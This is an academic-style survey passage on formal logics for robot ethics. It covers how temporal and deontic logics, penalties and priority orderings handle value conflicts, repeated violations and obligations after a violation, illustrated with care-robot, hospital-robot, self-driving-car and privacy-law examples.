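Priorities and weights both treat a value as something the agent either satisfies or gives up, but people often have a fallback in mind. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) adds two connectives to LTLf to express fallbacks. Ordered disjunction means "A if possible, otherwise B". Prioritised conjunction combines two such preferences and makes the first more important.

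In the care home, the first preference could be medicine in the evening, otherwise in the morning. The second could be getting permission to enter the bedroom, otherwise leaving a note. Each can be satisfied in two ways, so there are four combinations. A trace that achieves the *k*-th best of *n* combinations has a dissatisfaction score of *k*/(*n* + 1), and a trace that achieves none of them scores 1:

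| Medicine | Bedroom | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| evening | permission | 1/5 |
| evening | note | 2/5 |
| morning | permission | 3/5 |
| morning | note | 4/5 |
| any other outcome | | 1 |

The four combinations follow the order of priority, but the last row does not. If the robot gives everyone medicine in the evening without getting permission or leaving a note, it scores 1, the same as if it had done nothing all night. Failing completely on the less important preference cancels success on the more important one. The designer can avoid this by adding ⊤, the formula that is always true, as the last option for the bedroom. The second preference then has three options. Evening medicine with neither permission nor a note now scores 3/7, which is better than any outcome with morning medicine.

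This language suits conflicts that designers can foresee. It requires them to specify an acceptable substitute, which they don't have to do when they assign a weight. However, it ranks every pair of outcomes as better, worse or equal, so it cannot represent two options as incomparable.

### When people change their instructions

Some conflicts arise because a person's wishes change. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of Karli, who tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband about her prescriptions. The agent should treat the second statement as an exception to the first, without having to know how important each one is.

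The rules compare what each statement covers and, in some cases, which came first. For sensitive matters, the agent assumes that anything Karli has not permitted is forbidden.

| Permission | Prohibition | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Tell husband about prescriptions | Share no medical records (earlier) | tell him about prescriptions, but share nothing else |
| Share health conditions with children | Share no medical records (later) | share nothing |
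| Share medical records | Don't tell husband about prescriptions (earlier or later) | share anything except prescriptions with him |
| Share medical records | Don't upset husband (earlier or later) | share records unless this would upset him |

These rules favour prohibitions, because a broad prohibition cancels earlier permissions that fall within it, but a broad permission never cancels an earlier, narrower prohibition. If Karli bans the agent from telling her husband about her prescriptions and later says it may share all her records, the ban still applies. To lift it, she has to say afterwards that the agent may tell her husband about her prescriptions. Permission to share her prescriptions in general, or all her records with her husband, would be too broad.

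Olson and colleagues built the rules into a chatbot called SocialBot and tested it on 1,536 artificial dialogues about people's likes and dislikes, each with two statements about what the chatbot could share. It answered every question correctly. This is good evidence that the program follows the rules, but the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, so the test doesn't show whether the rules match what people mean.

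The approach also avoids the hardest conflicts, because it turns obligations into permissions. If Karli says the agent must tell her children about her health, the agent may tell them but has no duty to. It can therefore always comply by staying silent, which could be the wrong choice if a paramedic asks about her allergies. A planner with a value base would have to weigh that silence against her safety, but it has no rules for updating the value base when she changes her mind. An agent could combine the two approaches, using Olson and colleagues' rules to determine what each person currently wants and a ranking to determine what matters most.

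### When people disagree

So far, each robot has had one list of values or one person's instructions. Grandi and colleagues assume in their multi-agent framework that all agents share a single value base, and they deliberately leave open whether people impose it or the agents learn it. Parents who agree on every value in the list could still disagree about what the robot should do, because the order of the values can change its action. With one toy and two children, the robot gives the toy to one of them if having a toy ranks above equality. If equality ranks higher, the robot keeps the toy, because then the children are equal.

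*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, a position paper (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024), proposes temporal pluralism, in which a system serves different people's values at different times. A single decision may have to disappoint someone, but later decisions can make up for it. Klassen et al. measure how well each person has done so far at chosen moments and combine the results into one score.

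In their example, an assistant books restaurants for a group of friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of food. The score is the product of all these counts. We can work this out for two friends over twenty dinners:

| Bookings | After 10 dinners | After 20 dinners | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate throughout | 5 and 5 | 10 and 10 | 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500 |
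| 7 to 3, then 3 to 7 | 7 and 3 | 10 and 10 | 7 × 3 × 10 × 10 = 2,100 |
| All for one friend, then all for the other | 10 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 10 × 0 × 10 × 10 = 0 |

All three sequences end equally, but the score is higher for those that are fairer along the way. But if one friend gets nothing in the first ten dinners, the score stays at zero whatever happens afterwards, so the assistant has no reason to make it up to them. Adding the counts would avoid this, but then all three sequences would score 30. Klassen and colleagues leave open which scheme is best, and warn that a system might more easily make people's preferences more alike than satisfy a wide range of them.

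Taking turns works best for things people want repeatedly, such as a meal they like. It does not work for a value of the form "never". If one relative thinks a care robot must never restrain a confused patient and another thinks it should restrain him whenever he tries to leave, a robot that alternates between their values violates the first relative's value the first time it restrains him. No later decision can make G ¬restrained true of that trace. Somebody has to decide whose value takes priority in conflicts like this.

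### What remains after a justified violation

Suppose the care robot enters the bedroom because ten residents need their medicine. Even if that is the right choice, the man who was asleep may deserve an explanation. Philosophers use the term "moral residue" for what remains of an overridden obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* entry begins with a case from Plato's *Republic*, in which someone has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is no longer in his right mind. It would be wrong to return the weapon now, but the borrower presumably still owes it to his friend if the friend recovers.

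Nearly all moral theorists accept that people can at least appear to face moral dilemmas, as Cholbi notes in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal* (2016). They disagree about whether any dilemmas are genuine, meaning that the agent does wrong whatever it chooses. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) accepts that breaking an obligation may call for an explanation, an apology or compensation even when it isn't wrong. On this view, the need to make amends is evidence of a genuine dilemma only if there are also grounds for blame or guilt. Designers don't have to settle this debate, because a robot's choice can leave something to put right whether or not the dilemma is genuine.

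None of these frameworks derives such a duty from the conflict itself. In Grandi and colleagues' framework, the agent sets a value aside and then carries out the best plan. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot can suspend a norm for one step and follow it again at the next, but the suspension counts only as a numerical penalty in its calculation, and the robot owes nothing to the person whose phone call it interrupted. Li and colleagues' fallbacks can include leaving a note, but only if the designer listed it in advance as a substitute. Temporal pluralism comes closest, because it records who has lost out and can favour them later. But it can compensate people only by satisfying more of their preferences, which may not include an apology.

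The frameworks also differ in whether they treat a conflict as settled once the agent has acted. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1986) rejects the assumption that an agent's values always have a single ranking. People often have to choose before they have worked out how their values balance, and Levi argues that a rational choice then needs only to be "admissible", not the best. Grandi and colleagues draw on this work, and their qualitative ordering allows such choices. If privacy and medicine are on the same level, neither plan ranks above the other, so the robot may choose either without implying that one value outweighs the other. With weights, the conflict cannot stay unresolved, because even a tie means that the values balance exactly.

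However, the robot's plan looks the same whether or not the conflict was settled. If the designers want the robot to apologise for entering the bedroom, they have to add a value such as G(intruded → F apologised) themselves.

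## What happens when the same value is violated repeatedly?

Once the care robot has entered the sleeping man's bedroom for a good reason, none of its values counts against going in again. The value G ¬intruded ("the robot never intrudes") fails at the first intrusion, and nothing the robot does afterwards can change that, so a night with ten intrusions violates the same value as a night with one.

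When a value has the form G ¬p ("p is never true"), a single position where p is true makes the formula false for that trace and for every longer trace with the same beginning. A framework that ranks plans by which formulas they satisfy therefore gives no weight to violations after the first.

### Three blocked corridors

We can see how this affects a robot's conduct by extending the hospital example. Suppose the robot has to pass through three corridors, far from the operating theatre, and one person is blocking each. The person in the first corridor is wearing headphones and reacts only to the horn. The other two will move if the robot asks. As before, the horn makes *annoyed* true, asking makes *delayed* true, and the robot's desires rank below its values (μ = 3). Two of its possible plans are:

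- **One blast:** horn, move, ask, move, ask, move
- **Three blasts:** horn, move, horn, move, horn, move

| Level | Formula | One blast | Three blasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G ¬dangerous | satisfied | satisfied |
| 2 | G ¬annoyed | violated | violated |
| 3 | F destination | satisfied | satisfied |
| 3 | F(destination ∧ ¬delayed) | violated | satisfied |

The plans tie on both levels of values, so the robot chooses by its desires and sounds the horn three times. Its designers ranked annoyance above punctuality so that it would not annoy people to save time. The ranking prevents this only until the first unavoidable violation. If the robot had no desire to be punctual, the two plans would tie and it could choose either.

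The desire has the same weakness. Once the robot has asked one person to move, it is late, and further delays make no difference. A plan with one request and two blasts therefore ranks the same as the plan with one blast and two requests.

The outcome can also depend on when the robot plans. Suppose we replace G ¬annoyed with G ¬do(horn), using the action atoms from the 2023 paper by Grandi and colleagues. A robot that plans the whole route in advance still prefers three blasts. But if it replans after the first corridor, it evaluates the formula from that point on. Asking twice now satisfies the value, so it asks. Replanning would not help with G ¬annoyed, because *annoyed* is already true in the new starting state. It helps with G ¬do(horn) only because the new evaluation ignores earlier blasts, so a robot that replans after every corridor does not take into account how many times it has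 already sounded the horn that day.

### Counting violations

One remedy is to count violations. Grandi and colleagues compare their framework with the 2016 version of ETHAN's policy and acknowledge that the policy can track repeated violations. Its rules link specific actions in a given context to the values they violate, so a program could go through a plan and add one for every horn blast. (The 2013 prototype's ordering ignores repetition.) However, the policy has no temporal values and must attribute every violation to a single action. That suits the horn but not the patient waiting for a walking frame, because watering any one plant is acceptable, but watering all ten first makes the wait too long.

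A designer can make a value base count violations by replacing G ¬p with a separate formula ¬Xⁱ p for each position *i* (¬p, ¬X p, ¬XX p and so on). A trace violates the formula for position *i* if p is true there. The negation has to come first because Xⁱ ¬p is false whenever the trace ends before position *i*, which would penalise short plans.

This does not yet help in the corridors. In Grandi and colleagues' hospital model, no action makes *annoyed* false again, so it stays true from the first blast until the end of the plan. The formulas then measure how long people stay annoyed, and they favour a plan that sounds the horn as late as possible. The atom do(horn) is true only at the moment of a blast, so it gives the intended count:

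| Values | Violations with one blast | Violations with three blasts |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬annoyed | 1 | 1 |
| ¬Xⁱ annoyed, for positions 0 to 6 | 6 | 6 |
| ¬Xⁱ do(horn), for positions 0 to 5 | 1 | 3 |

With the last set of formulas at level 2, the robot sounds the horn once and then asks. The formulas need their own level, or several blasts could outweigh an unrelated value of the same rank. They also work best with the quantitative ordering, because the qualitative one depends on when each blast happens. If the robot waits one step before its only blast, it violates the formula for position 1, which the three-blast plan satisfies, so the two plans are incomparable under the qualitative ordering.

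The list needs one formula for each action in the longest plan the robot might make. For plans of up to *k* actions, the formulas contain *k*(*k* − 1)/2 "next" operators in total, which is 15 for six actions, 4,950 for a hundred and almost 50 million for ten thousand. The designer also has to choose *k* in advance, and the list does not count any blast beyond that limit.

Another encoding avoids positions. If we write *h* for do(horn), F *h* means that there is at least one blast, F(*h* ∧ X F *h*) at least two, and F(*h* ∧ X F(*h* ∧ X F *h*)) at least three. The designer can make the negation of each formula a separate value. A plan with more blasts then violates every value that a plan with fewer blasts violates, plus at least one other, so both orderings rank the plans correctly regardless of when the blasts occur. The length of the list now depends on the highest number of blasts worth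 distinguishing. If the list stops at ten, an eleventh blast does not affect the ranking. The designer can also place the formulas on different levels, for example by ranking "never more than two blasts" alongside safety and "no blasts at all" among the courtesies.

### Charging for each violation

Researchers in robot motion planning met the same problem with traffic rules, which a car sometimes has to break briefly. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro et al., 2013) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to pass a parked vehicle. The planner assigns a reward to each LTL formula, which a trace earns only by satisfying the whole formula, and looks for the trace with the highest total. Once the car has left its lane, it has lost the reward for "always stay in the right lane", and moving back does not recover it. If the designer used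 FG instead of G, a trace would earn the reward as long as the car eventually returned to the lane for good, no matter how many times it had left before.

*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) describes a planner that looks for the route to a car's destination with the lowest "level of unsafety", a measure of how much the route violates the safety rules. One of these rules, "do not change lanes frequently", is about repetition. The paper proves that the planner's solution converges to the best one, and reports tests in simulation and on an autonomous vehicle system.

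Kasenberg and Scheutz describe the technique behind this planner, and behind similar work from the same year, as "weighted skipping". The planner translates each rule into an automaton that reads the trace one step at a time, and it can incur a penalty to make the automaton skip a step. The automaton for G ¬*h* has two states, which we can call "intact" and "broken". If it reads a blast, it moves permanently to "broken". If the planner skips that step, the automaton stays "intact", so the rule remains in force after each violation and skipping the next blast incurs another penalty.

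The earlier planners assumed that actions have predictable effects, but Kasenberg and Scheutz extend the idea to settings that involve chance, and their vacuum robot suspends norms in this way. Suppose the hospital robot used their method with a weight of 5 for each blast. If we ignore discounting, one blast adds a penalty of 5 and three add 15, so the robot asks in the second and third corridors unless the penalty for the two delays together is more than 10. The norm still has to refer to the blast, not to lasting annoyance. Otherwise the robot would incur a penalty at every step after the first blast, and a second blast would add nothing.

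Their simplest experiment shows why a norm has to stay in force after it is violated. The robot's only norm is that all rooms are always clean. It can't avoid violating this norm, because a person makes a new mess with a probability of 0.2 at each step and the robot has to stop vacuuming to recharge. If the robot only maximised its chance of satisfying the norm, that chance would be zero whatever it did, so every course of action would be equally good. With a penalty for each step at which the norm is suspended, the robot moves between the rooms and vacuums for as long as its battery allows, then recharges and starts again.

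Discounting, however, makes later violations count less, so the robot can lower its total penalty just by postponing them. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a blast 200 steps from now adds about 0.67 to the total instead of 5. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider using the average penalty per step over an infinite run, but then temporary violations would not count at all. The time and memory their method needs also grow exponentially with the number of norms, because at each step the robot decides whether to keep or suspend each one, and twenty norms allow more than a million combinations.

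### Penalties for broken rules

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, attach penalties directly to written rules. Their main example is a self-driving car in a small town with fourteen locations. Some of its eleven policy rules grant permissions or settle conflicts between the others. The rest carry penalties of 1 to 3 points, a scale chosen for illustration. The car incurs a rule's penalty at every time step at which it breaks that rule, and the planner adds up the points for the whole plan.

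In an emergency, the planner minimises travel time first and penalties second. To get from location 6 to location 10, it chooses this plan:

| Drive | Speed and limit (mph) | Rules broken | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 45, limit 15 | speed limit, "Do not enter" sign | 3 + 3 |
| 8 to 7 | 85, limit 45 | speed limit | 3 |
| 7 to 9 | 45, limit 15 | speed limit | 3 |
| 9 to 10 | 85, limit 25 | speed limit | 3 |

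The plan takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 points. When there is no emergency, the order of priority is reversed, and the car takes a route that lasts 67 units, includes a stop for a school bus, and incurs no points.

The first drive incurs two penalties because it breaks two rules. An earlier framework by Harders and Inclezan would have counted it as a single non-compliant action. But the speeding penalty stops rising at 20 mph over the limit, so driving 60 mph over incurs the same penalty as driving 30 mph over. The total also depends on how the modeller divides up the map. Each drive takes one time step, so if the modeller added a location halfway along a road, the same speeding would incur 6 points instead of 3.

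Like other weights, points can let many small offences outweigh a grave one. Even if hitting a pedestrian carried 50 points, seventeen 3-point offences would come to 51. In an emergency, the planner would also accept any number of points to save one unit of time. Tummala and Inclezan therefore add a hard constraint that rejects any plan that breaks the rules protecting pedestrians and school buses. In one emergency test with people crossing the road, their car stopped and needed three steps, while the car using the earlier framework, which ranks such plans by length alone, drove on and needed two. If some harm to people is unavoidable, as in the trolley problem, the controller can replace the constraint with an instruction to minimise the total of the high penalties for breaking these rules, so the number of violations matters again.

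This more detailed comparison can take longer. The planner needed about 3.6 to 5.5 seconds per traffic problem with six speeds to choose from, and 12.6 to 18.6 seconds with eleven, while the earlier framework always took less than two. When Tummala and Inclezan made the program ignore rules about actions that were physically impossible at the time, the longest runs fell to under six seconds. In another domain, where an agent navigates nine rooms, their planner was faster than the earlier framework.

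### What counts as one violation?

To count or charge for violations, a program has to know where one ends and the next begins. Suppose one care robot leaves a patient without the walking frame for twelve steps in a row, and another does so six times for two steps each:

| Measure | One wait of 12 steps | Six waits of 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬stranded | violated | violated |
| Steps spent stranded | 12 | 12 |
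| Number of waits | 1 | 6 |
| Longest wait | 12 | 2 |

The right measure depends on the value. If the harm is that the patient cannot get to the toilet, the longest wait matters most. If each wait interrupts the patient's sleep, the number of waits matters more, and if the harm is exposure to a toxic substance, the total time does. One way to count the waits is to count the positions where *stranded* is about to become true, which satisfy ¬stranded ∧ X stranded. Switching to shorter time steps doesn't change the number of waits, unless it reveals gaps that the longer steps missed, but it increases the number of steps spent stranded, so any penalty per step needs adjusting.

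Weighted skipping can give a misleading count when a duty is overdue. Suppose a robot must close an outside door one step after opening it, but leaves it open for an hour. The planner could skip every step of that hour and incur a penalty for each. It incurs a much smaller penalty by skipping only the step at which the robot opened the door, because the automaton then never triggers the duty to close it. An hour's delay therefore carries no greater penalty than a delay of one extra step. Kasenberg and Scheutz's agent would find this lower-penalty interpretation even after the event, because at each step it reconsiders which past steps to skip.

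The penalty may also fail to reflect the number of victims. Kasenberg and Scheutz's norm against injury covers all humans in one formula, with a weight of 40,000 for each step of suspension. Their experiments include only one person, but if an accident injured five people at the same step, the penalty would be 40,000. If it injured them at five different steps, the penalty would be 200,000. With a separate norm for each person, the total would be 200,000 in both cases, apart from discounting. Tummala and Inclezan's rule about pedestrians applies to each location, so failing to stop for five people at one crossing counts as one violation.

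In the three corridors, each blast annoys a different person. The designer could therefore replace G ¬annoyed with three values, G ¬annoyed₁, G ¬annoyed₂ and G ¬annoyed₃. The one-blast plan violates only the first, so it is preferred under both orderings, and the designer needs no formulas for time steps. But this would not stop the robot from sounding its horn at the same person three times.

Even a single prohibition on a physical act leaves room for interpretation. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm push a cube across a three-by-three grid without entering the centre cell, and scored the same 400 runs in several ways. One agent, which discarded any push it predicted would be illegal, obeyed the rule in 97.8% of runs when the scoring considered only where the cube's centre came to rest. That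 fell to 65.5% when the scoring considered every part of the cube along its whole path. These figures show only whether a run contained a violation, and a count of violations would depend on further choices of this kind.

Another agent in the study was allowed to violate the rule, but each push that did so incurred a fixed penalty equal to half a cell's width of progress towards the goal. This agent got the cube to the goal in 95.8% of runs, but kept the cube entirely out of the centre cell in only 44.8%. The agent that discarded illegal pushes reached the goal in 66.2% of runs and kept the cube out of the centre cell in 65.5%. Because the penalty applies to each push, an agent that leaves the cube in the forbidden cell after two short pushes incurs twice the penalty of one that does so after a single push.

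"Eventually" values are different because F φ can fail only once, when the trace ends without φ. It can also succeed only once, so a robot that walks the dog twice gets no more credit than one that does so once. Even a rule about repeated events may hide repeated failures. Suppose a patient calls three times and the robot alerts a nurse only after the third call. The value G(called → F alerted) is satisfied, because an alert follows every call. A stricter rule requires an alert no later than the next call:

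G(called → X(¬called U alerted))

The part in brackets fails at the first two calls, so a program that checks it at each call would count two violations.

Weighted skipping cannot handle an "eventually" norm that has become impossible to fulfil. The automaton for F delivered stays in a non-accepting state until it reads a delivery, and skipping steps does not change that state. If the blood can no longer be delivered, no amount of skipping makes the automaton accept the run, and Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm has no acceptable course of action to choose. This problem does not arise in their experiments because all four norms begin with "always". A designer can avoid it by writing G delivered instead. The robot then incurs a penalty at every step until the delivery arrives, so the total penalty also reflects how late it is.

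### Should repeated harms add up?

With a plain G ¬p, the first violation makes the formula false and later ones make no further difference. Under Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights and Tummala and Inclezan's points, each further violation counts as much as the first (before any discounting), which is simple but not always right. A second blast may bother someone less because the first has already startled them, or more if they conclude that the robot is ignoring them.

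We can compare four assumptions in the three corridors. The first blast is unavoidable and costs 5. In each of the other two corridors, the robot chooses between another blast and a delay:

| Assumption | Cost of 1st, 2nd and 3rd blast | Total blasts if each delay costs 3 | Total blasts if each delay costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first counts | 5, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Each is half as bad as the last | 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 3 | 3 |
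| All are equally bad | 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Each is twice as bad as the last | 5, 10, 20 | 1 | 1 |

Here the assumption about repetition can matter as much as the weights. The reasons for expecting the harm to fall or rise with each repetition apply mainly when the same person is affected each time. If the robot startles three strangers in three corridors, the third has had no chance to get used to the horn, so adding up the harms is more reasonable. A designer who wants to model both cases has to count violations separately for each person.

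Some harms build up from actions that violate nothing. Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, argues that this is how AI systems in continuous use typically go wrong. For example, officials might follow a risk-scoring program's recommendations, with good reason each time. Gradually, their procedures come to depend on the program, and they lose the ability to review its recommendations. A count of violations would stay at zero. Detecting the problem requires counting the permitted actions, just as a hospital would have to count its robot's polite requests to notice that it makes forty an hour.

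Basir accepts that temporal logic is good for verifying properties of traces, but points out that it always needs an underlying model. If the model does not represent accumulation, a formula may be checkable without capturing how the harm comes about. Basir therefore proposes Petri nets, which consist of places that hold tokens and transitions that add or remove them. Each horn blast could add a token to a place, so the tokens there would give a count of the blasts. The designer declares certain distributions of tokens forbidden, and the system counts as responsible only if no sequence of events can lead to one.

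The hospital model supports this criticism. Once *annoyed* is true, a second blast in the same corridor leaves the state unchanged, so no formula about states can detect it. But the designer can fix this without a Petri net, by adding either atoms for actions or two propositions used as a binary counter, which can count up to three. Basir acknowledges that designers can add memory to a state in this way, but objects that it tends to obscure what the model means. This is a good argument for making accumulation explicit, though a clearly labelled counter would also do that.

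Basir also argues that if a forbidden state is reachable, a system that runs for long enough will reach it. This is plausible for a system that keeps exploring new behaviour, but not for a planner that reliably rejects every plan leading to such a state.

Forbidden states also rule out some plans without ranking the rest. If the limit is two blasts, a robot short of time will use both, because the net treats the second as no worse than the first. If all three people are wearing headphones, the robot cannot deliver the blood, however urgently the surgeons need it.

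## Can temporal logic express what is owed after a violation?

Under the value G(intruded → F apologised), a plan ranks lower if the robot enters a bedroom and never apologises. But the formula only describes traces, so it is true whether the robot apologises because it owes an apology or because it apologises to everyone it meets. The apology is a duty only because the designer put the formula in the value base. This is enough for ranking plans, but awkward when one norm refers to another, as in "if you break this rule, you must pay a fine" or "you may collect medical data if you may collect personal data".

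Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, distinguish four statements about a self-driving car. The car *will* change lanes if it ends up in the next one, even if it skids there and plays no active part. It *can* change lanes if it is able to, even if it never does. It *sees to it* that it changes lanes if its own action guarantees the change. And it *ought* to change lanes if it has an obligation to, which it may fail to meet.

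"Always" cannot stand in for "ought". If G p ("always p") is true, then p is true now, so "the car always keeps its distance, and it is not keeping its distance now" is a contradiction. A contradiction implies everything, including every possible answer to what the car should do next.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic, whose modern form goes back to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, has an operator O for "it is obligatory that". A proposition p is prohibited when it is obligatory that p be false (O¬p), and permitted, written P p, when it is not prohibited (¬O¬p).

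Standard deontic logic defines these operators in terms of ideal worlds, in which everyone meets their obligations. O p is true if p is true in every ideal world, and P p is true if p is true in at least one. The actual world may not be ideal, so an agent can fail to do what it ought to do. The logic requires at least one ideal world, so O p and O¬p can never both be true.

This assumption causes trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which come into force because an agent has violated another obligation. The best-known example is the gentle murder paradox:

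1. Smith ought not to kill: O¬kill.
2. If Smith kills, he ought to kill gently: kill → O gentle.
3. Smith kills.
4. So Smith ought to kill gently: O gentle.
5. Nobody can kill gently without killing, so in every ideal world Smith kills: O kill.

Lines 1 and 5 contradict each other, although the first three statements seem perfectly consistent.

Adding time solves some of these problems. A robot's duty not to intrude applies before it enters the bedroom, and its duty to apologise applies afterwards, so the two need not clash. But this doesn't help with Smith, who has to be gentle during the killing itself. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) also mentions a paradox that doesn't involve time. There ought to be no dog, and if there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign. But if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign.

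### A privacy law that LTL seems to get wrong

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, a paper presented at a conference on AI and law in 2015, argues that LTL may be unsuitable for real norms. The example is a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
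- Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

Suppose an agency without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses having collected it. But the agency never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal too, and nothing excuses that offence. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed with this reading.

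To write the Act in LTL, Governatori uses G for prohibitions. F seems the natural choice for permissions, because deontic logic defines P (permission) from O (obligation) in the same way as temporal logic defines F from G. For the excuse, Governatori defines a connective that is true if either the prohibited act never happens, or it happens and the compensation follows. The obvious formula would instead begin "if G ¬personal and personal", a condition that can never be true because G ¬personal means that no collection happens now or later.

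| What the formula is meant to say | Formula | On the agency's run |
|---|---|---|
| Without an order, collection is forbidden, but destruction compensates | ¬order → (G ¬personal ∨ F(personal ∧ F destroyed)) | true: destruction follows collection |
| With an order, collection is permitted | order → F personal | true: there is no order |
| If personal collection is forbidden, so is medical | G ¬personal → G ¬medical | true: personal collection happens |
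| If personal collection is permitted, so is medical | F personal → F medical | true: both happen |

All four formulas are true, so a checker would pass the agency's conduct as legal. The encoding also makes the opposite error of rejecting lawful conduct. An agency that obtains a court order but never uses it makes the second formula false, and one that uses its order to collect only personal information makes the fourth false.

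Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the encoding. "This is permitted" does not mean "this will eventually happen". They sort all possible runs into three classes, using ordinary LTL:

| Class | Formula (slightly simplified) |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G(¬order ∧ personal → F destroyed) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical) |
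| Violating | F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroyed))) |

The last formula is true if at some point there is no court order and the agency either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. The agency's run satisfies this formula, so the run correctly counts as a violation. Alechina and colleagues add that a realistic version would set a deadline for destroying the data and require that nobody read it first.

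The formulas above show that LTL can separate the legal runs from the illegal ones. Governatori had already conceded that the example refutes only one encoding, and that someone could sort the runs by hand and write formulas to match. He objected that people would then have done the legal reasoning themselves, and that we learn nothing by checking a system against formulas derived from its own runs. The second objection does not apply to these formulas, because they are not tied to any one system and could expose a violation in a new one. The first is fair, because Alechina and colleagues had to work out for themselves that permission to collect medical information depends on a court order, which the Act's third section does not mention.

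This matters when the law changes. Suppose an amendment also permits collecting personal information with the person's consent. The Act needs one new clause, and the permission to collect medical information follows automatically. In the LTL version, a designer has to replace *order* with *order ∨ consent* throughout, including in the parts about medical information. Defining a proposition *may_collect* once and using it everywhere reduces the risk of missing an occurrence, but the designer still has to work out by hand when it is true.

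Adding operators for obligation (O) and permission (P) does not by itself solve the problem, because standard deontic logic has it too, as Governatori points out. A run with a compensated violation is still legal in a sense, so if "permitted" means "true in at least one legal state", the violation itself counts as permitted.

### Ought as what every optimal action guarantees

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a logic called dominance act utilitarianism, developed by the philosopher John Horty. The logic represents the future as a tree of moments, and a history is one complete path through it. An action narrows the set of possible histories, but chance and other agents determine which one happens. Each history has a numerical value, such as the shortest time to collision along it. One action dominates another if, whatever the other agents do, its outcomes are never worse and are sometimes better.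 An action is optimal if no other action dominates it.

An agent ought to see to it that p if every optimal action guarantees p. For example, the following formula says that car α ought to see to it that, at every moment, it does not proceed unless it has been granted the right of way:

⊙[α cstit: G(¬granted → ¬proceed)]

The symbol ⊙ stands for "ought" and *cstit* for "sees to it that". The formula comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars from Intel's Mobileye division. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first wrote this rule as a duty not to proceed without everyone else giving way. They rejected that version because a car that skids and cannot help proceeding would then have a duty to make everyone else give way. But "if not granted, do not proceed" is logically equivalent to "granted or not proceeding", so the same inference applies to the new formula.

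Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also find a problem in RSS itself, which makes a car responsible only for avoiding its own collisions. They interpret this as allowing a car not to refrain from facilitating an accident between two other cars, for example by braking repeatedly. In this logic, deliberately refraining from refraining is equivalent to acting, so on this reading RSS allows the car to facilitate the accident.

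To check whether a system has an obligation, the program calculates the highest and lowest values that could follow each action available at the start. It discards any action whose best result is worse than another action's worst result. An ordinary model checker then tests whether every remaining action guarantees the formula. If so, the system has the obligation, though it may not meet it.

They tried this on a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. The car had no obligation to avoid collisions in any state from which a collision was possible, because a reckless driver could hit it whatever it did. In a modified model, the other driver avoided a collision unless the car refused to yield. When yielding had a high enough value, the car was obliged to avoid a collision at the next step. With different values, refusing to yield was also optimal, so the obligation disappeared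 and the checker reported that aggressive driving was permitted.

An "ought" of this kind summarises what the designer's numbers imply. It is useful for finding out which obligations follow from a controller's values, but the numbers could be wrong. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas later adapted the approach to learning agents in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024).

### Ought as a conclusion from rules with exceptions

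*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) uses a logic called DeoTEL, in which O p is a fact that a program adds to a state when a rule requires it, rather than a description of ideal worlds. Rules can have exceptions because the logic has two kinds of negation: ∼p means that p is explicitly false, and ¬p means only that there is no evidence for p. A default prohibition can therefore apply unless there is an explicit permission.

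DeoTEL handles gentle murder by weakening the assumption that O p and O∼p can never both hold. Both may hold in a state where either p or ∼p holds, because the agent has then violated one of the two obligations. When Smith kills, the program records a violated prohibition and continues, with a state that contains the killing, the prohibition on killing, the obligation to kill gently and the obligation to kill.

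For duties that last, Soldà and colleagues use "repeaters", which are markers that renew a duty at each step until a stopping condition is met or another rule cancels it. One of their examples is a pandemic rule:

G(positive → M(quarantine, negative))

This formula, in slightly simplified notation, means that whenever you test positive, you must stay in quarantine until you test negative. M marks a maintenance obligation, which the agent has to meet at every step, so each day outside quarantine counts as a separate violation. An achievement obligation, such as paying a fine by the end of the month, has to be met only once. It results in either one fulfilment, when the agent acts, or one violation, when the deadline arrives.

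We can apply this logic to the Privacy Act with four rules. Collecting personal information or medical information is forbidden unless explicitly permitted, a court order permits collecting personal information, and permission to collect personal information also permits collecting medical information. On the agency's run there is no court order, so no rule produces a permission, both prohibitions apply, and collecting medical information is a violation. Destroying the personal data does not change this, because compensating for a violation does not create a permission. If the law later accepts consent as grounds for collection, we can cover it by adding one rule.

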